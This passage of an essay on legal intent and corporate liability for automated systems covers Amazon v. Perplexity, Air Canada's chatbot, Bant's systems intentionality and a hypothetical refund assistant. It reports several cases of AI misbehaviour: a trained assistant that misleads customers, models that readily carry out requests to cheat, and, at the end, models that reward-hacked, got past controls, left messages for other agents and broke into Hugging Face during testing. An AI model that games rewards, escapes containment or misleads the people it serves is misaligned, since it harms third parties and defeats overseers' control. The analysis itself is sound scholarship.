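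So automation made SiRF the one who acted, though it had helped to show that Cablevision had not. The court that decided *SiRF* narrowed the rule in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), which concerned Wi-Fi equipment. Ericsson argued that D-Link performed a patented method because its products carried out every step automatically. The judges refused to extend *SiRF* that far because D-Link's customers owned and controlled the equipment that performed the method, whereas SiRF's own equipment had performed part of it. They noted that they had never found a seller to be a direct infringer merely because its product performed a whole method after the sale.

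Automation can't be the deciding fact, since it has counted in the maker's favor in one field and against it in another. *Ericsson* relies on who controls the equipment at run time. That rule is easy to apply to a router in somebody's house but harder to apply to modern software, which often runs partly on the customer's computer and partly on the developer's.

### Perplexity's assistant goes shopping

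Ropes & Gray (2026) describe such a system in their account of *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a phone charger on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The user's own computer carries out the instructions and sends every request that reaches Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

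Amazon had warned Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity launched anyway and declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have identified the agent to Amazon and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. The appeals court cancelled the order.

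Perplexity knew that people would use the Assistant on Amazon, and its refusal to label the Assistant suggests that it wanted to let them. But the judges never had to consider Perplexity's intention, because they found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. They held that access means entering a computer system, which only a person can do. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it was the user who had entered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had supported Perplexity in court, points out that this made questions about the AI's own intent irrelevant.

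However, calling the Assistant a tool does not establish that the customer was the one using it. The judges cited a definition of "person" that includes corporations and companies, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), so Perplexity could also have been the user. The judges chose the customer because Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions, which they did not regard as entering Amazon's computers.

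On this reading, accessing a computer is rather like burglary, which Kadish thought nobody could commit through someone else. A man who guides his friend round a shop by telephone has not entered the shop. Amazon also invoked California's computer crime law, which fits this reading less easily because, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, it also covers causing a computer to be accessed. The man on the telephone has arguably caused his friend to visit the back room. The judges said the customer was the person who accessed Amazon or caused the access. That is the least convincing part of the decision, because two people can cause the same thing and Perplexity's servers determined the route.

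*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the two comparisons. The choice matters because if Perplexity had employed a human shopper to log in for the customer, that shopper would have been the one entering. As with Cablevision's recordings, replacing the employee with software leaves the customer as the only person who could have acted.

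The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who used an AI browser. Their own conclusion doesn't entirely remove that worry, because if the user accesses the site, the user may also have done so without permission. The judges noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. In a comment on the case, Masnick and Moody (2026) argue that a person does the accessing and that the difficulty is working out which person.

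The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the result might have been different if Perplexity had exercised more control over the agent or if its servers had communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Their reasoning also assumes that a user sent the Assistant to Amazon, so it offers little help with agents that have broken into systems nobody told them to enter. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

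### Does it matter which computer sent the request?

To see how much it should matter morally where the browser runs, suppose a customer, Nadia, asks for headphones under sixty dollars. In one design the browser runs on her laptop, as Comet does. In another it runs in Perplexity's data centre, which logs in to Amazon with her password. In both designs she types the same words, the same model chooses the same headphones, and Amazon gets the same order. Perplexity's computers connect to Amazon's only in the second design, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether that would make Perplexity the one who enters.

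Some things that do matter tend to change with the location. In the second design, Perplexity holds Nadia's password, so a thief who broke into its servers might get thousands of accounts at once. The agent could also carry on after she closed her laptop, when she could no longer watch or stop it. These are good reasons for Amazon to worry more about that design and for Perplexity to bear more responsibility for it. But they concern risk and control, which don't depend on location alone. An agent on Nadia's laptop could also shop while she slept, and one in a data centre could ask for her approval at every step.

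A developer can also easily choose where the computer is located. Ropes & Gray advise that designs keeping the user's device as the point of contact are less likely to cause trouble under the hacking law. A company could follow that advice without changing what its agent does, what its users want or what the website's owner has forbidden. A test based on location is tolerable for a criminal law, where people need to know in advance what counts as breaking in, but it is a poor guide to who deserves the blame.

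It is better to ask who chose the feature that makes the conduct wrong. Anscombe's descriptions are useful here. The act is Nadia's under the description "buying headphones", which is not wrong, and Perplexity's under the description "concealing from Amazon that an agent is at work". Nadia may never have heard of a user-agent string, but Perplexity considered whether to identify its agent after receiving a warning, and made one decision for all its users. If the concealment was wrong, Perplexity committed that wrong intentionally, wherever the requests came from. It doesn't follow that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, because concealing an agent is different from accessing a computer.

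The same question helps when a user sets out to do harm. If Nadia tells the Assistant to buy headphones with a stolen card, she chose the feature that makes the purchase a crime, and Perplexity is in roughly the position Sony was in when people misused its video recorders. The question is less useful in Shane's case, because nobody chose the feature that makes his song an infringement.

Judges may soon need something of this sort. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that the decision invites courts to examine what an agent's provider does for its users. He says that at some "undefined and currently invisible line," the provider will become the one who acts. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs in the meantime.

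### The airline and its chatbot

This argument is harder to make when a company's own chatbot answers a customer, though Air Canada tried a version of it. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within ninety days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

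Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. He also found that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

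Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on what it told him. He didn't have to show that anyone at Air Canada wanted to mislead him, and Rivers did not find that anyone did. The airline probably gained nothing from the mistake until it refused to honour the chatbot's promise.

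A refund customer in version C could make the same kind of claim if the company had been careless. A small claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see how a company could present a chatbot to the public as its own and then disown its answers. Fraud would have been much harder for Moffatt to prove, because he would have had to find someone at the airline who knew the chatbot's answer was false or didn't care whether it was true.

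## Whose state of mind counts when the developer is a company?

A company such as Air Canada has no mind of its own, so a court deciding what it intended usually asks what some human being intended and whether that person's state of mind counts as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution. It was easy in *Quoine v B2C2*, where the man who wrote the trading software was also a director of the company. It is much harder when a company has thousands of employees and none of them wrote the words that misled the customer.

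Suppose instead that knowledge about version B of the refund assistant is split among three people at the company. Dana, a tester, knows that the assistant tells 8% of customers that the refund deadline has passed, but she has never read the refund terms and assumes this is true. Omar, a lawyer, knows the terms but has never seen the test results. Lucy, the finance director, knows that refund payments have fallen but hasn't asked why. All three are honest, but the assistant misleads 80,000 people a year.

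### Three ways to find a company's mind

American courts mainly use respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It works well for version A, because the programmer who wrote the false deadline on purpose is an employee. In Dana's company no employee has committed fraud, so the doctrine gives no basis for holding the company liable. The software's conduct doesn't provide one either, because, as the American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis writes on the Oxford Law Blogs, algorithms are not employees and have no mental states of their own.

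English courts have traditionally applied the identification doctrine, under which only a senior person who represents the company's "directing mind and will" can supply its state of mind. That means the board, the managing director and perhaps a few others, so Lucy might count but Dana and Omar would not. *Catching the corporate conscience*, by the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant, repeats James Gobert's complaint that the doctrine works best for small businesses, where it is least needed. A shopkeeper who programs her own chatbot can be held liable, while a large company can avoid liability because its directors delegated the work. In 2023 the UK Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to include senior managers, but one such person must still have had the guilty mind.

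A court can also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank failed to report these withdrawals, as the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. On this approach, Dana's company does know it is misleading people, because Dana knows what the assistant tells them and Omar knows it is false.

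Combining people's states of mind can show what a company knew, but not what it intended. Lucy wants lower refund payments, but combining her wish with what Dana and Omar know doesn't produce a plan to deceive anyone. The appeals court in the bank case treated wilfulness as a separate question and found evidence of it in the bank's indifference to its duties. Combining also fails if software has replaced the person who held one of the facts. If an automatic test had found the 8% and stored it in a file nobody opened, there would be no knowledge to combine with Omar's.

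Diamantis thinks these gaps give companies a reason to automate before the software is ready, because a company could be liable for what its staff do but not for what its software does.

### Software as part of the mind, or as staff

Diamantis's first proposal, in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), borrows from the philosophy of mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis applies the idea to algorithms that help a company think. A court would ask whether the software was doing work that employees would otherwise do, and what pattern of behaviour resulted. The court would then treat the company as having the state of mind it would find if employees had behaved in the same way.

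For the refund assistant, we should imagine a call centre whose staff give customers a false deadline 80,000 times a year. The mistake always favours the shop, and the correct terms are on the screen in front of them. A court would not believe that they had all misread the terms. It would find that the company knew, and probably that it had told them to give the false deadline.

But that conclusion relies on facts about people. Someone who repeats a false sentence all day with the truth in front of her nearly always knows what she is doing. A trained model can produce the same sentence just as often without anyone knowing, so the pattern is much weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind. Bant also notes that it is controversial to draw inferences about companies as if they were human. Diamantis can answer that the rule is meant to remove the reward for automating, whether or not the company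 really has the state of mind attributed to it. That is a respectable aim, but a court following it would be deciding what the company should answer for rather than finding out what it intended.

His other proposal treats some algorithms as employees. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis had argued that companies answer for employees because they control them and benefit from their work, and that both reasons apply to algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) turns this into a test under which an algorithm counts as "employed" if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm causes harm, the company is liable just as if a human employee had caused it. The refund assistant easily meets this test, since the company trains it, can switch it off and keeps the savings.

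This test is simpler, and it would help the customer in version C if the company's liability depended only on carelessness. It is less useful for fraud, because it doesn't explain how an algorithm could know a statement was false or be indifferent to whether it was true. The test can also give the assistant two employers. If the company sells the assistant to a shop, the company controls the training and collects a fee, while the shop controls the settings and keeps the refund money.

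### Reading a mind from a system

Bant argues that a company shows its state of mind in its systems, policies and practices, so she does not search for a mind inside it. She calls this view systems intentionality. A system is an organised set of steps for producing some conduct or result, such as a sales script, a complaints procedure or a piece of software. A policy is a general view of what the company is for and how it should operate, and a practice is a habit that staff pick up and pass on to newcomers. Bant identifies all three by looking at what the company does, whatever it has written down. If a casino publishes a policy on responsible gambling but its staff pursue profit at any cost, its actual policy is to pursue profit at any cost.

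A repeated result does not by itself establish intention. Bant considers such a pattern evidence neither for nor against it, although the pattern may lead an investigator to the system that produced it.

Once a court has identified the system the company actually used, it can ask what state of mind running that system involved. People set systems up to get something done, so running one is deliberate conduct. The company also intends a particular result if the system is the kind that would produce that result and always or usually does. It knows whatever it must know for the system to work. It is reckless if it unreasonably goes ahead despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it never investigates or corrects.

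Bant explains this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that she means to bake a cake and knows what flour is, even if a food processor does the mixing. If pancakes come out the first time, she may have made a mistake. If she changes nothing, makes pancakes again and starts charging for them, then she has a pancake recipe, even if the recipe card still says "cake". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, adds that the cook must prove any mistake, for example by showing that the food processor broke down. Failing to correct the supposed error supports the view that she meant to make pancakes all along.

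This differs from Diamantis's approach because it needs no comparison with human employees. It also means Dana's company can no longer defend itself just by showing that three people were honest. But it is unclear whether the company intended the false deadline. The assistant gives it in 8% of chats, which is not "usually", but that is about 220 times a day, which sounds like "always". This again raises the choice between looking at one chat and a year of chats, which also made it hard to decide what a company knows. Bant's attention to later conduct is more helpful, because a company that reads a year of complaints and leaves the assistant unchanged has made a new choice.

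### The college that stopped checking

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online diplomas that cost up to $20,000. The government paid the fees directly to the college, and the student owed the government the fees plus 20%. Students incurred the debt if they were still enrolled on a "census date" two weeks into each unit. The college recruited mostly through agents, who earned a commission once students passed that date. Some agents misled people about the debt or signed up people who couldn't do the course.

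The college had two safeguards. About 48 hours after an application, when the agent was no longer there, staff telephoned the applicant to check that they understood the debt and could manage the course. Staff also withdrew any student who never logged in and couldn't be reached. In 2015 agents complained that enrolment was too difficult and began to take their recruits to other colleges. On 7 September the college let agents make the call while with the applicant, and it stopped the withdrawals.

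| | Ten months before the change | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Students past the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those who never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share who didn't complete a single unit | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

The college's managers had good reason to expect this. They had discussed a report on a partner company that ran the same courses without the safeguards. About 85% of that company's students who passed the census date had never logged in. The managers also knew that about half of the college's own recruits were leaving before the census date, largely because of the withdrawals. Three weeks before the change, a manager urged the chief executive in writing to keep both checks. A government cap on loans stopped new enrolments in December 2015, but the college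 kept claiming fees for its existing students until the following September.

Australia's consumer regulator sued the college under a law that forbids "unconscionable" conduct in business, including systems of conduct. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave, and that a law about conscience did not cover "imperfect systems or carelessness". All seven judges ruled against the college, for different reasons.

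Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot held that a court may consider reasonably foreseeable risks, and that the college knew the misconduct was already common. They did not need to find that the college intended any misconduct. They accepted that there was a "real" difference between intending agents to mislead people and intending to keep more people enrolled while knowing that agents were misleading them. That difference did not change the outcome, because the college had taken advantage of those people either way.

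Justice Michelle Gordon went further. Citing Bant, she wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that a court could infer what the college wanted from the design of its enrolment process. The college removed the checks because they were stopping people from reaching the census date. It needed those people to get through to bring back the agents and the revenue, so she concluded that it had intended this. Justice James Edelman reached a similar result by separate reasoning. He wrote that a company can have intentions that no individual in it holds, and that this college could be taken to have intended more misconduct and unsuitable enrolments as a means to more profit. Bant reads Justices Simon Steward and Robert Beech-Jones as agreeing with the relevant part of Gordon's reasons.

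The earlier tests for separating aims from side effects give the college some support. It would have been just as pleased with six thousand keen students, so perhaps it aimed only at enrolments, as Martin aimed only at stopping fraud. But Martin's assistant did catch fraudsters, and it would have kept catching them if the honest customers had heard the truth. The college's checks mostly removed people who had not understood what they were signing, could not do the course or could not be found. Dropping the checks could bring in money by keeping those people enrolled, or by pleasing the agents, who were unhappy about losing commission when those people left. Both depended on the same people, so Gordon's inference seems right on these facts.

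The judges treated individuals differently. They held Blake Wills, an executive of the parent company, liable for his part in the scheme based on what he himself knew. He had to know the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but he did not have to know that the law would call it unconscionable.

The case is an uncertain guide for software developers, because the system was an enrolment process run by people on telephones. Gordon did list the default settings of automated programs among the evidence that courts might use, and Edelman referred to "automated processes". *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, predicts that the decision will apply to wrongdoing through AI, and the law firm Sparke Helmore advises clients with AI chatbots to test them and keep safeguards against known risks. But the judges did not have to infer the company's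 knowledge from its system alone, because the trial judge had found that the college's key managers, and Wills, knew about both kinds of risk. Dana's company, where nobody has put the facts together, would be a harder case.

Bant sees another difficulty in Edelman's reference to systems built "with the authority of senior persons". If that authority is required, responsibility would again depend on finding a guilty executive, and a company could deny responsibility for a bad habit that its managers never formally approved, even if it trained new staff in the habit and paid bonuses for it.

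English courts may be moving in the same direction. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, argues that they already reason about systems, without using the word, when they decide whether a parent company owes a duty to people whom its subsidiary has harmed. His examples are *Chandler*, about a worker with an asbestos disease, and *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, about pollution from a Zambian copper mine and Nigerian oil pipelines. He thinks the Australian case supplies the missing vocabulary. But these are negligence cases, in which a claimant has to prove carelessness rather than intention. They show that English judges will examine how a company organised its work, but give little reason to think they would infer a purpose from it.

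### "Administrative error"

Companies often explain automated harm as a fault in the system. An Australian inquiry into banking heard from a series of executives whose companies had spent years charging customers, usually through automatic deductions, for advice they never received. Bant recounts in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that the executives testified that they had not known, that their staff were honest and that old computer systems were partly to blame. The regulator tended to accept this and brought cases that didn't require proof of dishonesty. Commissioner Kenneth Hayne criticised it for treating what looked like dishonesty as incompetence. Bant calls automation a "perfect deflective foil" because nobody gains much by blaming a piece of code.

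She then applies systems intentionality, as a thought experiment, to the Australian government. From 2016 the government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits in the second would seem to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. People who couldn't produce old payslips to disprove this received a demand for money they didn't owe.

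Ministers first said the scheme was meant to protect the welfare system. When people began to report harm, the explanation changed to administrative error. The scheme ended in 2020, and a judge later called it "shameful". Bant concludes that the scheme's design points to a blameworthy state of mind in the government as a whole, one much more serious than the mistakes, ignorance and incompetence that ministers and senior officials admitted to.

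The approach deals well with the excuse. The software averaged people's incomes because its designers had built it to, so on Bant's definition there was no systems error. The design also shows that the government meant to average incomes and to demand money on that basis. It doesn't show that the government meant to demand money that people didn't owe, because officials might have believed that averaging was accurate enough. That belief became harder to defend with each person who proved the calculation wrong, so again the decision to carry on is better evidence of that intention than the original design.

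### Measuring what a company knows

If a company's knowledge lies partly in its computers, a court needs some way to decide which of the millions of stored facts it knows. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure this by how cheaply and reliably the company can look a fact up. Each way of finding out has an expected time T and three error rates, for retrieving the information (r), for any text that a model generates from it (g) and for checking the answer (v). If the errors are independent, the total error is

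ε = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v)

and the score for that way of finding out is

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

where τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for a fact is the highest that any available method achieves, and the company counts as knowing the fact if this reaches a threshold, which also depends on the context.

Suppose the fact is that the refund assistant gives false deadlines. We set τ at eight hours and the threshold at 0.8. Staff could compare a sample of chats with the order records by hand, a database query could make the same comparison, or a language model could summarise the complaints. We assume errors of 2% in retrieval and 1% in checking for each of the two comparisons, and 10% in retrieval, 8% in generation and 5% in checking for the language model.

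| Method | Time | Chance of no error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by hand | 40 hours | 97% | 0.16 |
| Database query | 1 hour | 97% | 0.86 |
| Summary by a language model | 1 minute | 79% | 0.78 |

The best score is 0.86, so the company knows about the false deadlines even if nobody has ever run the query. If it had only the other two methods, it would not know. The result also depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If we reduce τ to one hour, the query scores 0.49 and the language model 0.77, and the company no longer knows, although nothing about the company has changed.

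Most people would say that this company could easily have found out, not that it knew. The law calls this constructive knowledge, meaning what someone ought to have known, and Perrier intends the measure to cover it. The measure seems most useful in cases of wilful blindness. If a company suspected a problem and refused to run a query that would take only an hour, it is harder to explain the refusal by anything except a wish not to know. But a company could also lower its score by deleting its chat logs, so a court would need to treat the deletion as a choice too. The score doesn't depend on purpose, so Clara's and Martin's companies get the same score because they have the same logs and the same query.

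### Carelessness that looks like purpose

The college's argument about "imperfect systems" failed on its facts, but it points to a general weakness in inferring intention from systems. A badly designed process can harm people as regularly as one designed with bad intent. On Bant's account, a system has failed only if it didn't run as it should, for instance because somebody skipped a step. A system that was a bad idea from the start but runs perfectly therefore hasn't failed.

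In version A, the programmer copied the refund deadline from an out-of-date page and believed it. Every step of the software works, and the assistant gives the false deadline to every customer. Because it always produces this result, Bant's test gives a reason to find that the company intended it. Yet nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone or knew that the date was wrong. Bant's partial answer is that a company knows only what it needs to know to run the system. On this view, the company knew which date it was giving but not that the date was false, since the assistant would run just as well with a true one. That answer works on the first day, but it would not and should not work after a year of complaints.

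Version C is a more awkward case. The assistant makes the same small error year after year, the company knows about it, and a check would cost more than the company wants to spend. But a cook who burns one cake in 5,000 and doesn't buy a better oven doesn't intend to burn cakes. If keeping a system always counted as intending everything it regularly does, every large company would intend all of its known errors. The right charge would be recklessness if the decision to carry on was unreasonable, and otherwise there should be no charge.

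Requiring the company to prove a mistake adds to the problem. If a harmful result is enough to presume intention, and a company can escape only by finding a broken part, the law comes close to strict liability, which needs no guilty mind. Strict liability may be a good rule for automated harm, but Bant doesn't want to rely on it alone because it can't distinguish a company that cheats from one that slips up. That distinction affects penalties and the company's reputation. If courts presumed intention too readily, her approach would lose the distinction too, and courts would apply the word "intentional" to companies that were only careless.

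The trial judge in the college's case said that the position would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. He could not have worked out which it was from the enrolment figures alone, but he also had the managers' emails, the minutes of their meetings and, most importantly, the date on which the college removed two checks that it knew were working. A company that removes a safeguard has to think about what the safeguard does, whereas a company that never had one may not have thought about it. Dana's company would look much more like the college if it had once checked every deadline against the shop's records and stopped doing so when refunds went up.

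## What if the system learned the behaviour and nobody chose it?

Managers at Captain Cook College dropped two checks on a particular day, knowing that the checks worked. When a company trains an AI system, there may be no day on which anyone makes a comparable decision. In version B of the refund assistant, the false deadline emerged in training without anyone writing or proposing it, and the managers learned of it from a test report. Even so, people made decisions throughout, and several of those decisions affected whether the false deadline would appear and whether it would last.

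### Where a choice can enter

The company sets the objective. It rewards the assistant for low refund payments, so turning away an honest customer is rewarded as much as turning away a fraudster. The company could have penalised the assistant both for paying bad claims and for refusing good ones, and the false deadline would then have reduced the assistant's reward. Choosing the cruder measure doesn't show that anybody wanted to mislead customers, since the shop already knows what it paid out but would have to examine each claim to know what it owed.

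Next, suppose the company chooses its training data from recordings of its old call centre, keeping only the calls that ended without a refund. Staff there gave a false deadline by mistake in 2% of calls. On the earlier figures, half of the customers who hear the truth never collect their money, compared with nine in ten of those who hear the false deadline. About 3.5% of the calls the company keeps therefore contain a false deadline. Selecting calls by result nearly doubled the share that contained the mistake, even though nobody listened to the recordings.

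The company then trains several assistants and picks one. Say it has three, which differ only in how often they give the false deadline.

| Assistant | Chats with the false deadline | Refunds paid in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | $20.00 million |
| Second | 3% | $19.52 million |
| Third | 8% | $18.72 million |

A manager who looks only at the last column will pick the third without having heard of the false deadline. Selection can also make a rare accident likely. If each training run has a one in ten chance of producing the habit, a company that trains one assistant will probably avoid it. A company that trains ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one with the habit, and choosing the assistant that pays out least will tend to pick that one.

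Before the test, the managers could truthfully have said that they weren't aware of misleading anyone, but they can't say so once they have the test report. (The rule on wilful blindness covers managers who avoid testing so as not to receive such a report.) After that, releasing the assistant is a decision to allow the false deadline, and so is each later decision to keep the assistant in service.

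In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it has to decide when to actively shape a model's attitudes and behaviour and when to leave them to ordinary training data and generalisation. It doesn't assume that traits which arise by default are truer, safer or more the model's own, and it accepts responsibility for not intervening. But a developer can be responsible for a trait without having intended it, in the way that a football captain who agrees to a coin toss chooses the toss but not the result. Unlike the captain, a developer can often change the result afterwards.

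### Keeping what turns out to pay

Suppose a grocer buys a second-hand scale in good faith, and it reads 8% too heavy. He notices the error when his takings rise, and he keeps using the scale for the extra money. He didn't build it or bend its spring, but most people would say that from then on he is cheating his customers.

The argument for treating learned behaviour the same way is that people often design things by keeping what works. An engineer who tries fifty alloys and keeps the strongest has designed a strong part, even if she can't explain why the alloy is strong. If a developer reviews what training has produced, finds a false sentence that saves $1.28 million a year and keeps it for the savings, the sentence is there because of what it does for the company. On this view the sentence is a designed outcome, and it matters little that a training procedure produced it before any person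 thought of it.

Tolerating something isn't the same as aiming at it. A second grocer has an identical scale and knows that it reads heavy, but a new one costs more than he wants to spend this year. The extra money plays no part in his thinking, and he wouldn't mind if the scale corrected itself. He is knowingly overcharging people, which is bad enough, but he doesn't keep the scale in order to overcharge them.

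Both sides seem right about their own grocer, so a third grocer is the difficult case. He keeps the scale because he likes the extra money, but he would never have bent the spring himself, and if the scale broke he would buy an accurate one. By Bratman's criteria he doesn't intend the overcharging, because he would do nothing to bring it back. I think the criteria are too lenient. He wouldn't restore the fault, which shows that he has a scruple about starting a wrong, but he still keeps this scale for the money it takes from his customers. He would have replaced it if somebody had offered him the same sum to do so.

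So the argument works only when "because it pays" was somebody's reason for keeping the behaviour, not just a benefit of it. Even then, only keeping the behaviour is intentional, and whatever happened before the discovery is still an accident. In version C, the errors save the company $3,200 a year and a check costs $50,000. It is hard to believe that anybody kept the errors for the sake of $3,200, so the company is probably like the second grocer. In version B, somebody could easily have kept them for $1.28 million, but an investigator would still need to find out whether anybody did.

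A developer may also keep a learned behaviour without knowing what it is. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, imagines a trading program that has access to market data and a Twitter account and is told to make as much money as possible. It places orders and rapidly withdraws some of them, and it reposts news items before and after it trades. The price of a share collapses, the program makes a profit, and investors sue for market manipulation. Its designer can say that he never told it to repost anything and knew only that it was making money.

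He kept the program because it made money, but he knew it only as "a profitable strategy", so the profit was a designed outcome and the manipulation wasn't. His position gets worse when the investors complain, because he can then learn what the strategy may consist of. If he reads the complaint and restarts the program for the sake of the profits, his case is much closer to the first grocer's.

### Asking without spelling it out

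Developers may also find it convenient that a trained system fills in the details. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of this. In their first study, 597 participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning the reported number in cents for each roll. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

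Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a machine to do it. One of these groups wrote a rule stating what the machine should report for each number on the die. Another chose one of three sets of training examples, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

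| How the participant gave the reports | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and many of them cheated, at almost the same rates as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people because they allowed more discreet cheating, but the share who delegated was about the same for every method.

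Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who types "if the die shows one, report six" has to write down a lie, which someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid. The rule-writers in the experiment correspond to the programmer in version A, and the people with the dial to the managers in version B.

These figures measure what people asked for, since the classification depended on the instruction and not on what the machine reported. The 15% includes only people who chose full accuracy. The other 85% counted as at least partly cheating, including people who moved the dial by a single notch. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels on the dial, but that doesn't remove this problem. The sums involved were also tiny.

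The larger difference from real business is that participants in the game could earn more only through dishonesty, so someone who chose "maximize profit" can hardly have had anything else in mind. A shop, by contrast, can reduce refunds by selling better shoes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a manager who sets a vague goal secretly wants customers deceived. It does show that the absence of a written instruction is weak evidence of innocence, because many people will ask indirectly for a result they wouldn't request explicitly.

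In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for an AI model. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the rule-writers. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The models overwhelmingly carried out requests for full cheating, while about half of the people who received such requests refused, even though Köbis and colleagues paid them to comply. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

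A worker's refusal matters to the question of intent because it forces the manager to decide. If a call centre worker objects to giving a false deadline, the manager must either drop the idea or insist on it, and insisting leaves evidence. If an automated system carries out the objective without any objection, the manager never has to make that choice.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this. The models were looking for answers to the test. It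 had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up.

Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes several earlier decisions like those the refund company makes. Its training rewarded models for completing tasks. It later found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also ran them without the monitoring it used on much of its other work, which it later estimated would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

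The company also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent get forbidden internet access and leave messages for other agents. The people who led the response to a related failure in early July didn't know what that activity meant, and the tests resumed.

Training strengthened whatever earned reward, which could explain why the cheating survived, but a training procedure doesn't act for reasons. OpenAI says it recognised the pattern only afterwards, so on its account nobody chose to keep the cheating for the sake of better scores. The company didn't benefit either. Some agents already had the answer but carried on for days because they had misjudged how OpenAI graded the test, and the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

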